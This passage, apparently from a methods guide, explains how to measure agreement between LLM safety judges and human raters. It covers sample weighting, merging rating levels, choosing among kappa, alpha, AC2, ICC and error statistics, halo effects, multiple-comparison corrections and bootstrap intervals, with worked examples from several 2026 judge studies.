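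The other figures change less. Accuracy at telling harmful replies from the rest rises from 89.0% in the sample to 97.1% in use, and kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.72. For QWK, the team adds up the weights in each cell of the cross-table instead of counting replies, then applies the usual formula. Weighting by gold level works the same way. The 200 invented replies give the figures for the 90 / 6 / 3 / 1% mix if each harmless reply counts 1.5 times (90 / 60) and each severe reply 0.13 times (1 / 7.5).

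Weights can't make up for a shortage of cases. The 67.8% estimate depends heavily on two missed replies. It would have been 81% if people had found one miss and 51% if they had found four. Checking 50 alarms and 150 of the other replies would have been better, since misses are harder to measure.

Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, show how much this can matter with real ratings. They studied whether a verbal habit planted in one chatbot's replies passes to models trained on those replies. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, marked whether each reply showed the habit. For each of two habits, three people checked 100 replies, half of which the judge had marked "yes". Yang and colleagues then recalculated kappa using the share of replies the judge had marked "yes" in the full set.

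| Habit | Judge's "yes" rate in the full set | Kappa in the sample | Kappa at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with a follow-up question | 22.3% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Slipping in a phrase of advice | 3.7% | 0.78 | 0.40 |

They attribute the fall to 0.40 to the way kappa behaves when one answer is rare, but this explains only part of it. For the second habit, people confirmed 43 of the judge's 50 "yes" verdicts (86%) and 46 of its 50 "no" verdicts (92%), and found the habit in the other four "no" replies. The judge therefore caught 43 of the 47 cases in the sample, or 91%. But "no" verdicts make up 96.3% of the full set, and if 8% of them are wrong, the judge catches only about 29% of the cases there. By the same estimate, people would find the habit in about 11% of all replies, nearly three times the 3.7% that the judge marked "yes".

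This estimate depends on four replies that the judge missed. If it had missed one instead, the estimate would be that it catches about 62% of cases. The sample was also balanced across model families and test conditions, and weighting by verdict alone doesn't correct for that. Still, the judge may overlook most cases, which would be a more serious problem than an artifact of kappa, and the 0.78 didn't reveal it.

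The unweighted figure of 0.78 describes the judge on the test sample, and the weighted figure of 0.40 is the estimate for all the replies it rated. Yang and colleagues are right to report both and to use the lower one when they discuss results for that habit. A developer who plans to run the judge on next month's traffic needs the weighted figure, and has to recalculate the weights if the traffic changes. The unweighted figures are enough for comparing two judges on the same replies.

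A team can also test the weights by using them to estimate a quantity it already knows. For a separate comparison of four judges, Keough sampled 1,200 responses from strata defined partly by severity, with at least 15 from each combination of conditions. The weighted average of the original judge's sycophancy scores in this sample was 1.592, compared with 1.597 in the full set of 8,830 responses. A larger gap would have suggested a mistake in the weights or the sampling.

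### Merging levels

When severe ratings are rare, the developer can also merge levels so that each remaining category contains more replies. In the invented table, merging levels 2 and 3 turns groups of 25 and 15 into one of 40. If the developer will treat both levels the same way, such as by sending the reply to a human reviewer, the two-category result also matches that decision better than the full scale does.

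Merging levels removes some disagreements and makes others look worse. The judge and the gold label differ on 54 of the 200 invented replies. Combining levels 0 and 1 into one category and levels 2 and 3 into another removes 33 of those disagreements, including five over severe replies that the judge rated only serious. The other 21 all count the same, although 13 are between neighbouring levels and one is over a severe reply rated harmless.

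The result also depends on where the team sets the cutoff. The table shows the three kappas given earlier alongside the accuracy at each cutoff.

| "Harmful" means | Share harmful | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or higher | 40% | 84.0% | 0.667 |
| Level 2 or higher | 20% | 89.5% | 0.656 |
| Level 3 | 7.5% | 95.0% | 0.558 |

Accuracy and kappa move in opposite directions because fewer replies count as harmful as the cut rises. A team that chose the cut after seeing the results could report 95% accuracy for a judge that misses eight of 15 severe replies. The cut should depend on how the judge will be used, and the report should list which levels fall on each side. Golchin and Wetter, for example, counted "moderately unsafe" responses as safe, so a judge that rated such a response completely safe would count as fully agreeing with the experts.

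Good agreement after merging levels does not show that a judge agrees with humans on the original levels. In Keough's study of 73 responses, the judge's yes-or-no verdict, which came from a scale for whether the model had refused, had a kappa of 0.78 with the human consensus. But the judge's scores on that scale had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with the average human scores, and its scores on a separate sycophancy scale had a correlation of only 0.23. A developer could perhaps rely on this judge for a yes-or-no answer, but not to decide which of two responses is worse.

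Merging levels loses less information when the judge rarely uses some of them. Keough's rubric described only levels 1, 3 and 5 of its five-level scales, and across the four judges at most 3.3% of sycophancy votes fell on 2 or 4, so the sycophancy scale in effect had three levels. Reducing the refusal scale to two categories also lost little information about sycophancy. The yes-or-no verdict explained 31% of the variation in the original judge's sycophancy scores, and the full refusal scale could have explained at most 35%. The full scale would also have left most of the remaining variation unexplained, because refusing a request and flattering the user are different behaviors.

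*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) seems to show a much larger loss. In this study, GPT-4o judged how well other models had revised the entry requirements for clinical trials. Ten experts rated 160 of the revisions, giving 200 pairs of human and judge ratings. On a scale of 0 to 4, QWK was 0.694, within the range for pairs of experts (0.531 to 0.823). On a yes-or-no question about whether the revision was acceptable, kappa was only 0.292 and varied about three times as much as QWK. Ro and Abbasi-Asl conclude that the yes-or-no question discards information about partial agreement, and they use the five-level score as their main measure.

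The choice is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. Kappa for two categories is often lower than QWK for the same ratings, as the invented table showed earlier. *RECITE* also collected the yes-or-no answers as separate ratings instead of merging scores. The judge accepted 20% of GPT-4o's own revisions, although it gave 75.3% of them a 3 or higher and 25.0% a 4. For most of the other models, too, the acceptance rate was close to the share of 4s. The judge apparently applied "acceptable" only to almost perfect revisions. If the experts used a lower standard, kappa would be low even if they and the judge agreed closely about quality.

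A team that wants a two-category result should collect ratings on the full scale, since yes-or-no ratings can't be turned back into levels. It should merge the ratings during analysis, using a cutoff it chose in advance. It can then report both versions and see what the merging removed.

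## Choosing statistics for a rubric with several dimensions

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares two sets of ratings on one dimension, but many studies have more than two raters, missing ratings, or scores from 0 to 100, and most rubrics have several dimensions. The table gives QWK and six alternatives for the 200 invented replies, first for the judge and then for a judge that rates every reply 0.

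| Statistic | Judge | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| QWK | 0.754 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.730 | −0.243 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.755 | 0 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.730 | undefined |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.686 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error, in levels | 0.315 | 0.675 |

On the same ratings, the judge's agreement and correlation scores range from 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the statistic. A reader who sees only "agreement was 0.90" can't tell whether the judge was good or the statistic tends to give high values.

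### Alpha, AC2 and the intraclass correlation

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, but it works with any number of raters. It compares every pair of ratings that a reply received, so a reply with three ratings contributes three pairs, and a reply with only one is excluded. To calculate chance disagreement, it pools all raters' ratings and draws pairs from the pool, regardless of who gave them.

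Alpha suits studies in which not everyone rates everything. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with six Rwandan clinicians on answers to questions from community health workers. The judges rated every answer but each clinician rated only some, so the researchers used alpha for whole groups and QWK and Kendall's tau-b for pairs.

The ordinal version of alpha measures the distance between two levels by counting the ratings that lie between them, plus half of those at each end. The pool for the invented table holds 240, 85, 51 and 24 ratings at levels 0 to 3, so the distance from 0 to 1 is (240 + 85) / 2 = 162.5, while the distance from 2 to 3 is only (51 + 24) / 2 = 37.5. Alpha squares these distances, so confusing a harmless reply with a minor one counts almost 19 times as much as confusing a serious one with a severe one,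 though most safety teams would want the opposite. The interval version uses the level numbers themselves and gives 0.755 here, so a report should name the version it used.

Gwet's AC2 is less affected by lopsided ratings because it estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that raters guess only on items they find hard, and it treats ratings concentrated at one level as a sign that few items were hard. For a scale with *k* levels:

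- AC2 = (weighted agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
- chance agreement = *T* / (*k*(*k* − 1)) × Σ *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of all ratings at each level, and *T* is the sum of the agreement weights, which run from 1 for an exact match to 0 for the largest possible error. In the invented table, weighted agreement is 0.954. Chance agreement is 0.554 under AC2 and, in effect, 0.812 under QWK, so AC2 is 0.897 and QWK is 0.754.

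However, a judge that always answers 0 gets an AC2 of 0.771. In the earlier sample, where 90% of replies are harmless and 1% are severe, the real judge's AC2 is 0.965 and the constant judge's is 0.967. AC2 can reasonably describe how consistently two people apply a rubric when nearly every item deserves the same rating, but it is a poor test of whether a judge finds rare severe replies. Anyone who reports AC2 should include the constant judge's score beside it.

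The intraclass correlation (ICC), which QWK closely resembles, suits numerical scores, such as ratings from 0 to 100 or averages of several raters. Its formula is:

- ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

The rater variance comes from raters who score higher or lower than others on average. The absolute-agreement ICC, shown here, includes this variance, and the consistency ICC leaves it out. For the hypothetical judge that rates each of five replies one level too high, the consistency ICC is 1.00 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.83. Software also offers an ICC for the average of the raters, which is 0.86 on the invented table instead of 0.755. That version describes the reliability of an average of the judge's rating and the gold label, which nobody plans to use. A judge study normally needs the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rating.

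### Rank correlations and mean absolute error

Spearman's correlation replaces each rating with its rank and computes an ordinary correlation between the ranks. Kendall's tau compares how the two sets of ratings order pairs of replies. In the invented table, the judge and the gold labels both give different ratings to the two replies in 8,979 pairs. They order 8,433 of these pairs the same way and 546 the opposite way. Kendall's tau-b divides the difference between those counts by a total adjusted for ties, which gives 0.686. Tau-b is the right version for ordinal ratings because ties are very common on short scales.

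Both correlations ignore a constant shift in scores, so they suit studies that only need a ranking. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 question-answering set-ups on clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and safety. The judges' overall rankings of the set-ups had a Spearman correlation of 0.916, though they disagreed about which was best. Their QWK on the safety of individual answers was only 0.251. Averaging over more than a hundred answers per set-up removes much of the disagreement, so a correlation between system rankings gives little evidence about the judge's rating of any one reply.

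Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance, in levels, between the judge's rating and the gold label. Dividing it by the length of the scale gives a normalised MAE, which can be compared across scales. For the invented judge, this is 0.315 / 3 = 0.105. Dev and colleagues scored judges this way on four benchmarks, including HarmBench, which contains harmful requests and models' responses to them. With a single rubric, GPT-4.1 had a normalised MAE of 0.098 on HarmBench, or about 0.3 of a level on a scale of 0 to 3. Prometheus, an older open model trained specifically to grade, had 0.346, or just over one level.

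These figures are easy to understand, but part of the error may come from the gold labels. Dev and colleagues set each label by counting how many of three people voted yes on whether the response carried out the harmful request. A gold label of 1 means that one of the three voted yes, but the judge's rubric defined 1 as minimal help with the request. If a response gives minimal help and all three people decide that this doesn't count, the gold label is 0, and a judge that follows its rubric is scored as wrong by one point.

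MAE also doesn't correct for chance. In the mostly harmless sample, always answering 0 gives an MAE of 0.150, better than the real judge's 0.188. Something similar may have happened in another of Dev and colleagues' tests, where judges rated from 0 to 6 how well AI agents had completed DNA-ordering tasks. With an automatically optimised prompt, four different models had the same normalised MAE, 0.188, and the same standard errors when compared with the baseline. Most likely, the prompt made all four return the same ratings, perhaps one rating for everything. An error of 0.188 doesn't look alarming by itself, since people without biology training scored 0.187 on a different benchmark in the same report.

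The table matches common designs to statistics.

| Rating design | Main statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| One gold label and one judge rating per item, ordered levels | QWK | Linear kappa, offset, cross-table |
| Three or more raters, or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, version named | QWK for each judge–human pair |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Cohen's kappa | Sensitivity and false alarms |
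| Nearly all ratings at one level | Serious-case sensitivity, on a sample with enough serious cases | QWK; AC2 only beside a constant judge's |
| Scores from 0 to 100, or averages | ICC, absolute agreement, single rating | MAE and offset |
| Only the ranking matters | Kendall's tau-b or Spearman | The number of items ranked |
| Readers need the error in scale points | MAE | The best constant judge's MAE |

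### Why dimensions should stay separate

Rating 200 replies on five dimensions gives a team 1,000 pairs of ratings. Pooling them all in one cross-table can produce high agreement even when the ratings contain no information about the replies.

Suppose a judge and a person rate replies on two dimensions. On dimension A, each gives 0 or 1 at random, and on dimension B, each gives 2 or 3 at random. Within either dimension they differ by one level half the time, so the mean squared disagreement is 0.5. This equals the disagreement expected by chance, so QWK is 0.

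Pooling the two dimensions leaves the observed disagreement at 0.5 but spreads the ratings evenly over four levels. This raises the disagreement expected by chance to 2.5, so QWK becomes 1 − 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.80. The raters agree only that dimension B gets higher ratings than dimension A, which they would know without reading the replies.

The dimensions in real rubrics also differ in their average ratings, though less sharply. Fatyanosa and colleagues report a figure for each dimension and a pooled figure for the two judges in the Indonesian study.

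| Dimension | QWK between the two judges | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.584 | 0.77 |
| Completeness | 0.711 | 0.71 |
| Safety | 0.251 | 0.66 |
| All ratings pooled | 0.652 | 0.71 |

The plain average of the three QWKs is 0.515, well below the pooled 0.652. Safety has the lowest QWK but also the smallest average difference, so a study that reported only the average difference would make safety look like the judges' best dimension.

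Fatyanosa and colleagues attribute the low safety QWK to both judges scoring near the top of the scale, at about 4.8 out of 5. In their results, this is true only of GPT-4o-mini, whose safety scores average 4.86 across the 22 set-ups, while Claude's average 4.22. The gap of 0.64 is nearly as large as the mean absolute difference of 0.66, so almost all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini rating answers as safer than Claude did. Reporting the offset for each dimension would have made this obvious.

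### Four ways to summarise several dimensions

A report should always give agreement for each dimension separately, even when it also gives a headline figure. Most teams want to know what they can use the judge for, and they can learn this from the separate results.

A plain average measures how well the judge does on a typical dimension if all dimensions matter equally, but they rarely do, and a high score on one can offset failure on another. Fatyanosa and colleagues also had three nutrition experts rate 50 answers. The table shows the QWK between two of those experts, and between each judge and the consensus of all three. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

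| | Factuality | Completeness | Safety | Plain average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert against expert | 0.780 | 0.752 | 0.160 | 0.564 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.133 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.674 | 0.585 | 0.480 | 0.580 | 0.480 |

Claude's plain average is slightly higher than the experts' because of its score on safety, where the experts hardly agree with each other. On the two dimensions where they do agree, Claude scores about 0.11 and 0.17 lower than they do. An average also needs a rule for dimensions where kappa is undefined. If the average leaves out such a dimension, readers may assume the judge passed it.

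The lowest agreement score across the dimensions shows whether the judge has a serious weakness on any of them, so it is a suitable statistic when every rating will trigger some action. It tends to underestimate agreement, however, especially when a rubric has many dimensions. If a judge's true QWK is 0.70 on all five dimensions and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the five will be about 0.64 on average. A report that gives the lowest score should name the dimension, since weak agreement on tone calls for a different response than weak agreement on suicide risk.

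The team can also measure agreement on a composite score by combining each reply's ratings into one number, such as their sum, and comparing the judge's numbers with the human ones. This is the right test if the developer will only use the combined score, but errors on different dimensions can cancel out. For example, the human raters gave the earlier reply about a tight chest a 2 for risk detection and a 0 for harmful detail. A judge that gave it 0 and 2 would have the correct total while missing the heart-attack risk and wrongly reporting a dangerous instruction. Using the worst rating instead of the sum wouldn't catch this either, because it is 2 in both cases.

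A judge can agree with human raters much more closely on a composite score than on the separate dimensions. Suppose five dimensions all reflect one underlying quality, and the correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.60 on each. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the averages of the five will be 0.88. This helps anyone who wants to know the overall quality of a reply, but it doesn't make the ratings on any single dimension more trustworthy.

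### Failures that overall figures hid

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to people with psychosis in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. They wrote 16 messages based on published case descriptions and collected replies from four models. Two people and three language-model judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus.

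That panel's kappa was highest, at 0.97, for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check in the text. It was lowest, at 0.34, for whether the reply encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. The evaluation is meant to find replies like one model's advice to build a "physical or metaphysical barrier", given to a user who believed that shadowy forces were after their powers. A developer could use this panel to check for referrals to care, but not to check whether a chatbot encourages delusions.

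Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is too abstract a criterion for the judges. The human raters may have found it hard too. Their kappa of 0.80 covers all seven criteria together, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on this one. They were not clinicians, though clinicians had helped to write the criteria. With only 64 replies per criterion, a few different verdicts could also change a kappa of 0.34 considerably.

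In the Indonesian study, the main problem was the human ratings. The three experts' average safety scores for the same 50 answers were 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66, so they disagreed about how safe a typical answer was. GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.92. Because the experts barely agreed with each other on safety, a judge can come close to their level of agreement without giving valid scores, and Fatyanosa and colleagues rightly call the safety scores unvalidated. Dividing each judge's QWK by the experts' QWK would have hidden this problem. GPT-4o-mini would have reached 83% of the human figure on both safety and completeness, making the two dimensions look equally well validated.

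The paper also recommends Claude Haiku for teams that need some indication of safety, because its QWK with the consensus is 0.480. This advice is weaker because the consensus averages three experts' very different standards, and three other experts might have produced a different consensus. Writing clearer safety levels and collecting new ratings would help more than changing the judge.

The choice of human pair also matters for factuality. The two experts in the table had a QWK of 0.780, but the ordinal alpha for all three experts was 0.592. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests the third expert agreed less with the others. A study with three raters should therefore report the QWK for all three pairs.

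In the Rwandan study, averaging over the 11 criteria hid errors in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.1 was the only judge whose average strictness was close to the clinicians', but it was too lenient on some criteria and too harsh on others, and it matched the clinicians on only four. The other judges matched them on zero to three. Combining judges helped little, since the best weighted panel matched on five criteria and a panel that weighted all five judges equally matched on one.

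Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if, with 95% probability, its expected score was within 0.20 points of theirs on a five-point scale. This tests the difference in average scores, so a judge could pass by giving the right mix of scores to the wrong answers. Agreement on individual answers was low, with an average QWK of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Between two clinicians it was 0.32, even though they had discussed their scores to bring each pair within one point.

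No judge matched the clinicians on potential for demographic bias. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some. The judges did not fail this way on a related criterion, understanding of the local context, so a combined "fairness and context" score could have hidden the problem. AC2 or within-one accuracy could also have hidden it if the clinicians found little bias overall.

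### The halo effect

A halo effect occurs when one overall impression influences the ratings on every dimension. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character were suspiciously similar. A judge might rate a warm, well-organised reply as safe on every dimension, or lower all of a reply's ratings because it missed one warning sign. The separate ratings then contain less information than they appear to.

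To look for a halo, researchers can correlate each pair of dimensions across replies, once with the judge's ratings and once with the human ones. If risk detection and harmful detail correlate at 0.3 in the human ratings and 0.8 in the judge's, the judge is probably not rating them separately. (A pre-registered audit of essay scoring, covered below with repeated runs, also measured halo.)

Noise in the human ratings complicates the comparison because it lowers the observed correlation between dimensions. If two dimensions truly correlate at 0.70 but each human rating has a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation will be only 0.42. A very consistent judge would show a higher correlation even without a halo effect. Averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise but would not remove any halo effect they share.

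A more direct check is whether the judge's errors on one dimension depend on the gold label for another. For example, the team could split all replies that people rated 0 for harmful detail by their gold label for risk detection. If the judge's average rating for harmful detail is 0.1 where risk detection was good and 0.9 where it was poor, the quality of risk detection is affecting the judge's ratings for harmful detail. This check requires replies that do well on one dimension and badly on another, like the one about the tight chest, so the sample should include some.

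A judge can also score dimensions too independently. One system in the Indonesian study produced almost worthless answers. GPT-4o-mini gave them an average of 1.08 for factuality and 4.62 for safety, apparently because an answer with no content contains no dangerous advice. Claude gave them 1.60 and 3.03. In the separate sample of 50, the experts gave truncated answers and non-answers an average of 1.75 for factuality and 1.50 for safety. They seem to have considered failing to answer a clinical question unsafe in itself. Claude's lower safety score was closer to the experts' ratings of such answers, even though it might look like a halo effect.

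Asking for each dimension in a separate call removes one possible cause of a halo. When a language model rates all the dimensions in one call, it generates the later ratings with the earlier ones in its context, so a harsh first rating can affect the rest. Williams and colleagues obtained all 11 scores from one call. Reese and colleagues asked one question per call, so each judge needed 448 calls to rate the 64 replies once, instead of one call per reply. Separate calls don't remove a halo completely, because the judge still reads the same warm or careless reply each time.

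Separate calls also don't always improve accuracy. Dev and colleagues compared a single call with one call per rubric item on a set of biology questions. Separate calls reduced the normalised MAE for three smaller models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155). The error rose slightly for GPT-4.1 (from 0.120 to 0.144) and GPT-4o (from 0.131 to 0.146), though differences that small could be due to chance. On the DNA-ordering tasks, separate calls produced a higher error for all five models. The rubric items were yes-or-no points that the researchers added up, so the test doesn't measure halo on ordinal dimensions.

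A team can choose between rating all dimensions in a single call and rating each in a separate call by having its judge rate the same replies both ways, then comparing the agreement and the correlations between dimensions. If it keeps the single call, it should also vary the order of the dimensions to check whether order affects the ratings. If people rated all the dimensions on one page while the judge rated them separately, a difference in halo may come from the procedure.

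### Testing several dimensions at once

The more dimensions a team tests, the more likely it is to find a difference that isn't there. Suppose a judge is equally good with two prompts, and the team tests for a difference on each dimension at the usual 5% level. With one dimension, the chance of a false finding is 5%. With five independent dimensions, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%, and with 11 it is 43%.

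The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method also keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with a gradually looser threshold, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is meant to ensure only that, on average, no more than 5% of the reported findings are false. It finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. The table applies all three methods to five invented p-values.

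| p-value | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.300 | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni threshold | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |
| Holm threshold | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 4 |

Holm's method is a better default than Bonferroni because it gives the same protection against false positives and never yields fewer significant results. Benjamini–Hochberg suits exploratory work, such as choosing which of 30 criteria to examine more closely.

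Software often applies the Bonferroni correction by multiplying the p-values by the number of tests instead of dividing the threshold by it. The two methods are equivalent, but using both corrects twice. Dev and colleagues did this with their 20 tests for the DNA-ordering tasks. Their test statistics confirm that they had already multiplied the printed p-values by 20, but they then compared these values with 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Their table marks four differences as significant at the 5% level, and a single correction would have given seven.

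Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. A team that will approve a judge only if it passes on every dimension doesn't need a correction, because one lucky result can't get a bad judge approved. A team does need one if passing on any single dimension would be enough, or if it will report whichever dimension came out best. When the aim is to find faults, a strict correction can lead the team to dismiss a real weakness on the dimension that matters most. A suspicious result on that dimension is a reason to collect more ratings, even if it is no longer significant after the correction.

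Calculating the seven statistics at the start of this section for each of five dimensions produces 35 numbers, and some of them will look good for almost any judge. Before comparing any ratings, the team should therefore name the most important dimensions as well as the main statistic in its short note. The report should label everything else as exploratory.

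## Putting bootstrap intervals on the agreement scores

On the 200 invented replies, the judge's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.754. Another 200 replies from the same source would give a somewhat different QWK, even with the same judge, raters and rubric. A 95% interval gives a range for the QWK that an unlimited supply of such replies would produce. The method's coverage is the share of its intervals that would contain that value over many repeated studies. The method is sound if its coverage is 95%.

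The calculation is awkward for QWK because every reply affects both the observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, avoids most of the algebra by treating the sample as if it were the full population of replies and drawing new samples from it.

### Resampling the rated replies

For the invented study, the program would be:

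```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 200 of the 200 replies at random, with replacement
    build the 4 x 4 table of gold and judge levels
    if QWK is undefined, add 1 to a counter
    otherwise, store QWK
sort the stored values
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and the counter
```

"With replacement" means the program puts each reply back before the next draw. A typical resample leaves out about 37% of the replies and includes others twice or more.

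Each resampled reply keeps its own gold label and judge rating. If the program drew gold labels and judge ratings separately, it would break the link between them, and the QWKs would scatter around zero. The bootstrap function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, draws them separately unless the user sets its "paired" option. The program also has to recalculate chance disagreement for each resample, because the mix of levels changes. It needs the full list of levels too, since a small resample can lack a middle level and cause the numbering error described earlier.

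If the team ran the program again, each end of this interval would typically shift by about 0.004 with 1,000 resamples and about 0.001 with 10,000.

A single reply can move the result much further. The table shows how QWK changes with the number of times a resample includes the one severe reply that the judge rated harmless, when every other reply appears exactly once.

| Times drawn | Share of resamples | QWK |
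|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.777 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.754 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.732 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.711 |

### An approximate interval for the invented table

A large-sample formula gives a similar interval without any resampling. For a reply with gold level *g* and judge level *j*, let *a* be the average squared distance from *g* to all the judge's ratings, and *b* the average squared distance from *j* to all the gold labels. Then:

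- contribution of the reply = ((1 − QWK) × (*a* + *b*) − (*g* − *j*)²) / mean squared disagreement expected by chance
- standard error of QWK = standard deviation of the contributions / √*n*

In the invented table, the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.626, so the standard error is 0.626 / √200 = 0.044. The approximate 95% interval is 0.754 ± 1.96 × 0.044, or roughly 0.67 to 0.84. This calculation doesn't replace the bootstrap, but it is a useful check on the bootstrap program. If the program gave an interval of 0.74 to 0.77 for this table, it would almost certainly contain an error.

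The severe reply that the judge rated harmless accounts for about a quarter of the variance behind that standard error. All 15 severe replies together account for 56%, and the 104 harmless replies that the judge rated correctly account for 2%. With linear weights the standard error is also 0.044, but the severe reply rated harmless accounts for 8% of the variance.

If that reply had not been in the sample, QWK would have been 0.777 with an interval of about 0.70 to 0.85, and the team would have reported higher agreement with more confidence. The bootstrap can't account for missing errors like this, because it only redraws replies already in the sample. Suppose a judge rates a severe reply as harmless once in every 500 replies. About two-thirds of samples of 200 replies will contain no such error, and neither will any resample drawn from them.

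### Percentile, BCa and large-sample intervals

The percentile interval is the easiest to explain, and it never extends past 1. It can also be asymmetric, which suits a statistic with more room to fall than to rise. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026), Llama-4 rated the severity of depression from 77 psychiatric notes. Its weighted kappa with the average of three psychiatrists' ratings was 0.70, with a bootstrap interval of 0.55 to 0.80. That interval extends 0.15 below the estimate and 0.10 above it, whereas the large-sample formula would have put both ends at the same distance from 0.70.

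The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) method uses the same resamples but adjusts which percentiles become the ends of the interval. It first finds the share of resamples with a QWK below the original 0.754, and shifts both percentiles if that share isn't half. It then leaves out each reply in turn to measure how lopsided the replies' contributions are, and shifts the percentiles again. If exactly half the resamples of the invented table fell below 0.754, BCa would use the 1.9th and 96.9th percentiles, which would lower both ends of the interval by about 0.005.

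A shift that small doesn't matter, and we can't estimate it well from this sample, because about four-fifths of the lopsidedness comes from the same severe reply. BCa is most useful in samples of a few hundred items with many moderate errors. With very few items, or with one error that outweighs the rest, BCa can move the ends of the interval on almost no evidence.

| Method | Suits | Fails when |
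|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | QWK and most other statistics, on a few hundred items | Items or clusters are few, which usually makes the interval too narrow |
| BCa bootstrap | Statistics with lopsided resamples | One item determines the correction, or many resamples are undefined |
| Large-sample formula | Planning, and checking the program | QWK is near 1 (the interval can run past 1), or the sample is small |
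| Wilson interval | Proportions, such as accuracy or sensitivity | The statistic isn't a proportion, or the items are not independent |

If a judge matches the gold label on 30 replies out of 30, the percentile bootstrap and the normal-approximation formula both give an interval of zero width for exact accuracy. The Wilson interval, which contains the true proportions that could plausibly have produced the count, runs from 89% to 100%.

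Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested interval methods on tens of thousands of simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the percentile bootstrap also fell short of 95%. On a real benchmark of 20 questions, some normal intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width. Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian alternative did well even on very small samples.

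Those simulations concern accuracy, so they don't show how far a QWK interval falls short with 200 replies. They apply directly to serious-case sensitivity, which is a proportion of a small group. In the invented table, the judge found 27 of the 40 serious or severe replies, and the Wilson interval for that 67.5% is 52% to 80%. For the severe replies alone, 7 of 15 gives an interval of 25% to 70%. The interval for QWK doesn't show how uncertain the judge's detection of severe harm is.

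### Several replies to one prompt

The calculations so far assume that the 200 replies are independent. Many studies collect several replies to each prompt, and a judge that misunderstands a prompt will probably misrate more than one of its replies. The usual measure of this loss of information is the design effect:

- design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of replies per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. Suppose the 200 invented replies are five to each of 40 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 replies carry as much information as 91 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 0.044 to about 0.066, and the interval widens to about 0.63 to 0.88. The table shows other ways to collect 200 replies, with the same correlation.

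| Prompts × replies | Design effect | Standard error of QWK | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.044 | ±0.09 |
| 100 × 2 | 1.3 | 0.050 | ±0.10 |
| 40 × 5 | 2.2 | 0.066 | ±0.13 |
| 20 × 10 | 3.7 | 0.085 | ±0.17 |

For QWK, *ρ* is the correlation between the replies' contributions, which depend mostly on the judge's errors. Five severe replies to one prompt therefore might not raise *ρ* much if the judge rated some correctly and others wrongly with no pattern.

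Real correlations vary too much for a team to assume 0.3 without checking. In tests of models' abilities, Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 among maths problems that were variants of one template and 0.037 among programming tasks from the same code repository. With five replies per prompt, those values would give the invented table standard errors of 0.088 and 0.047, respectively. In the maths test, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates.

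To account for clusters in the bootstrap, the team draws 40 prompts with replacement and includes all five replies each time a prompt comes up. If the raters scored several turns of one conversation, the team draws whole conversations instead.

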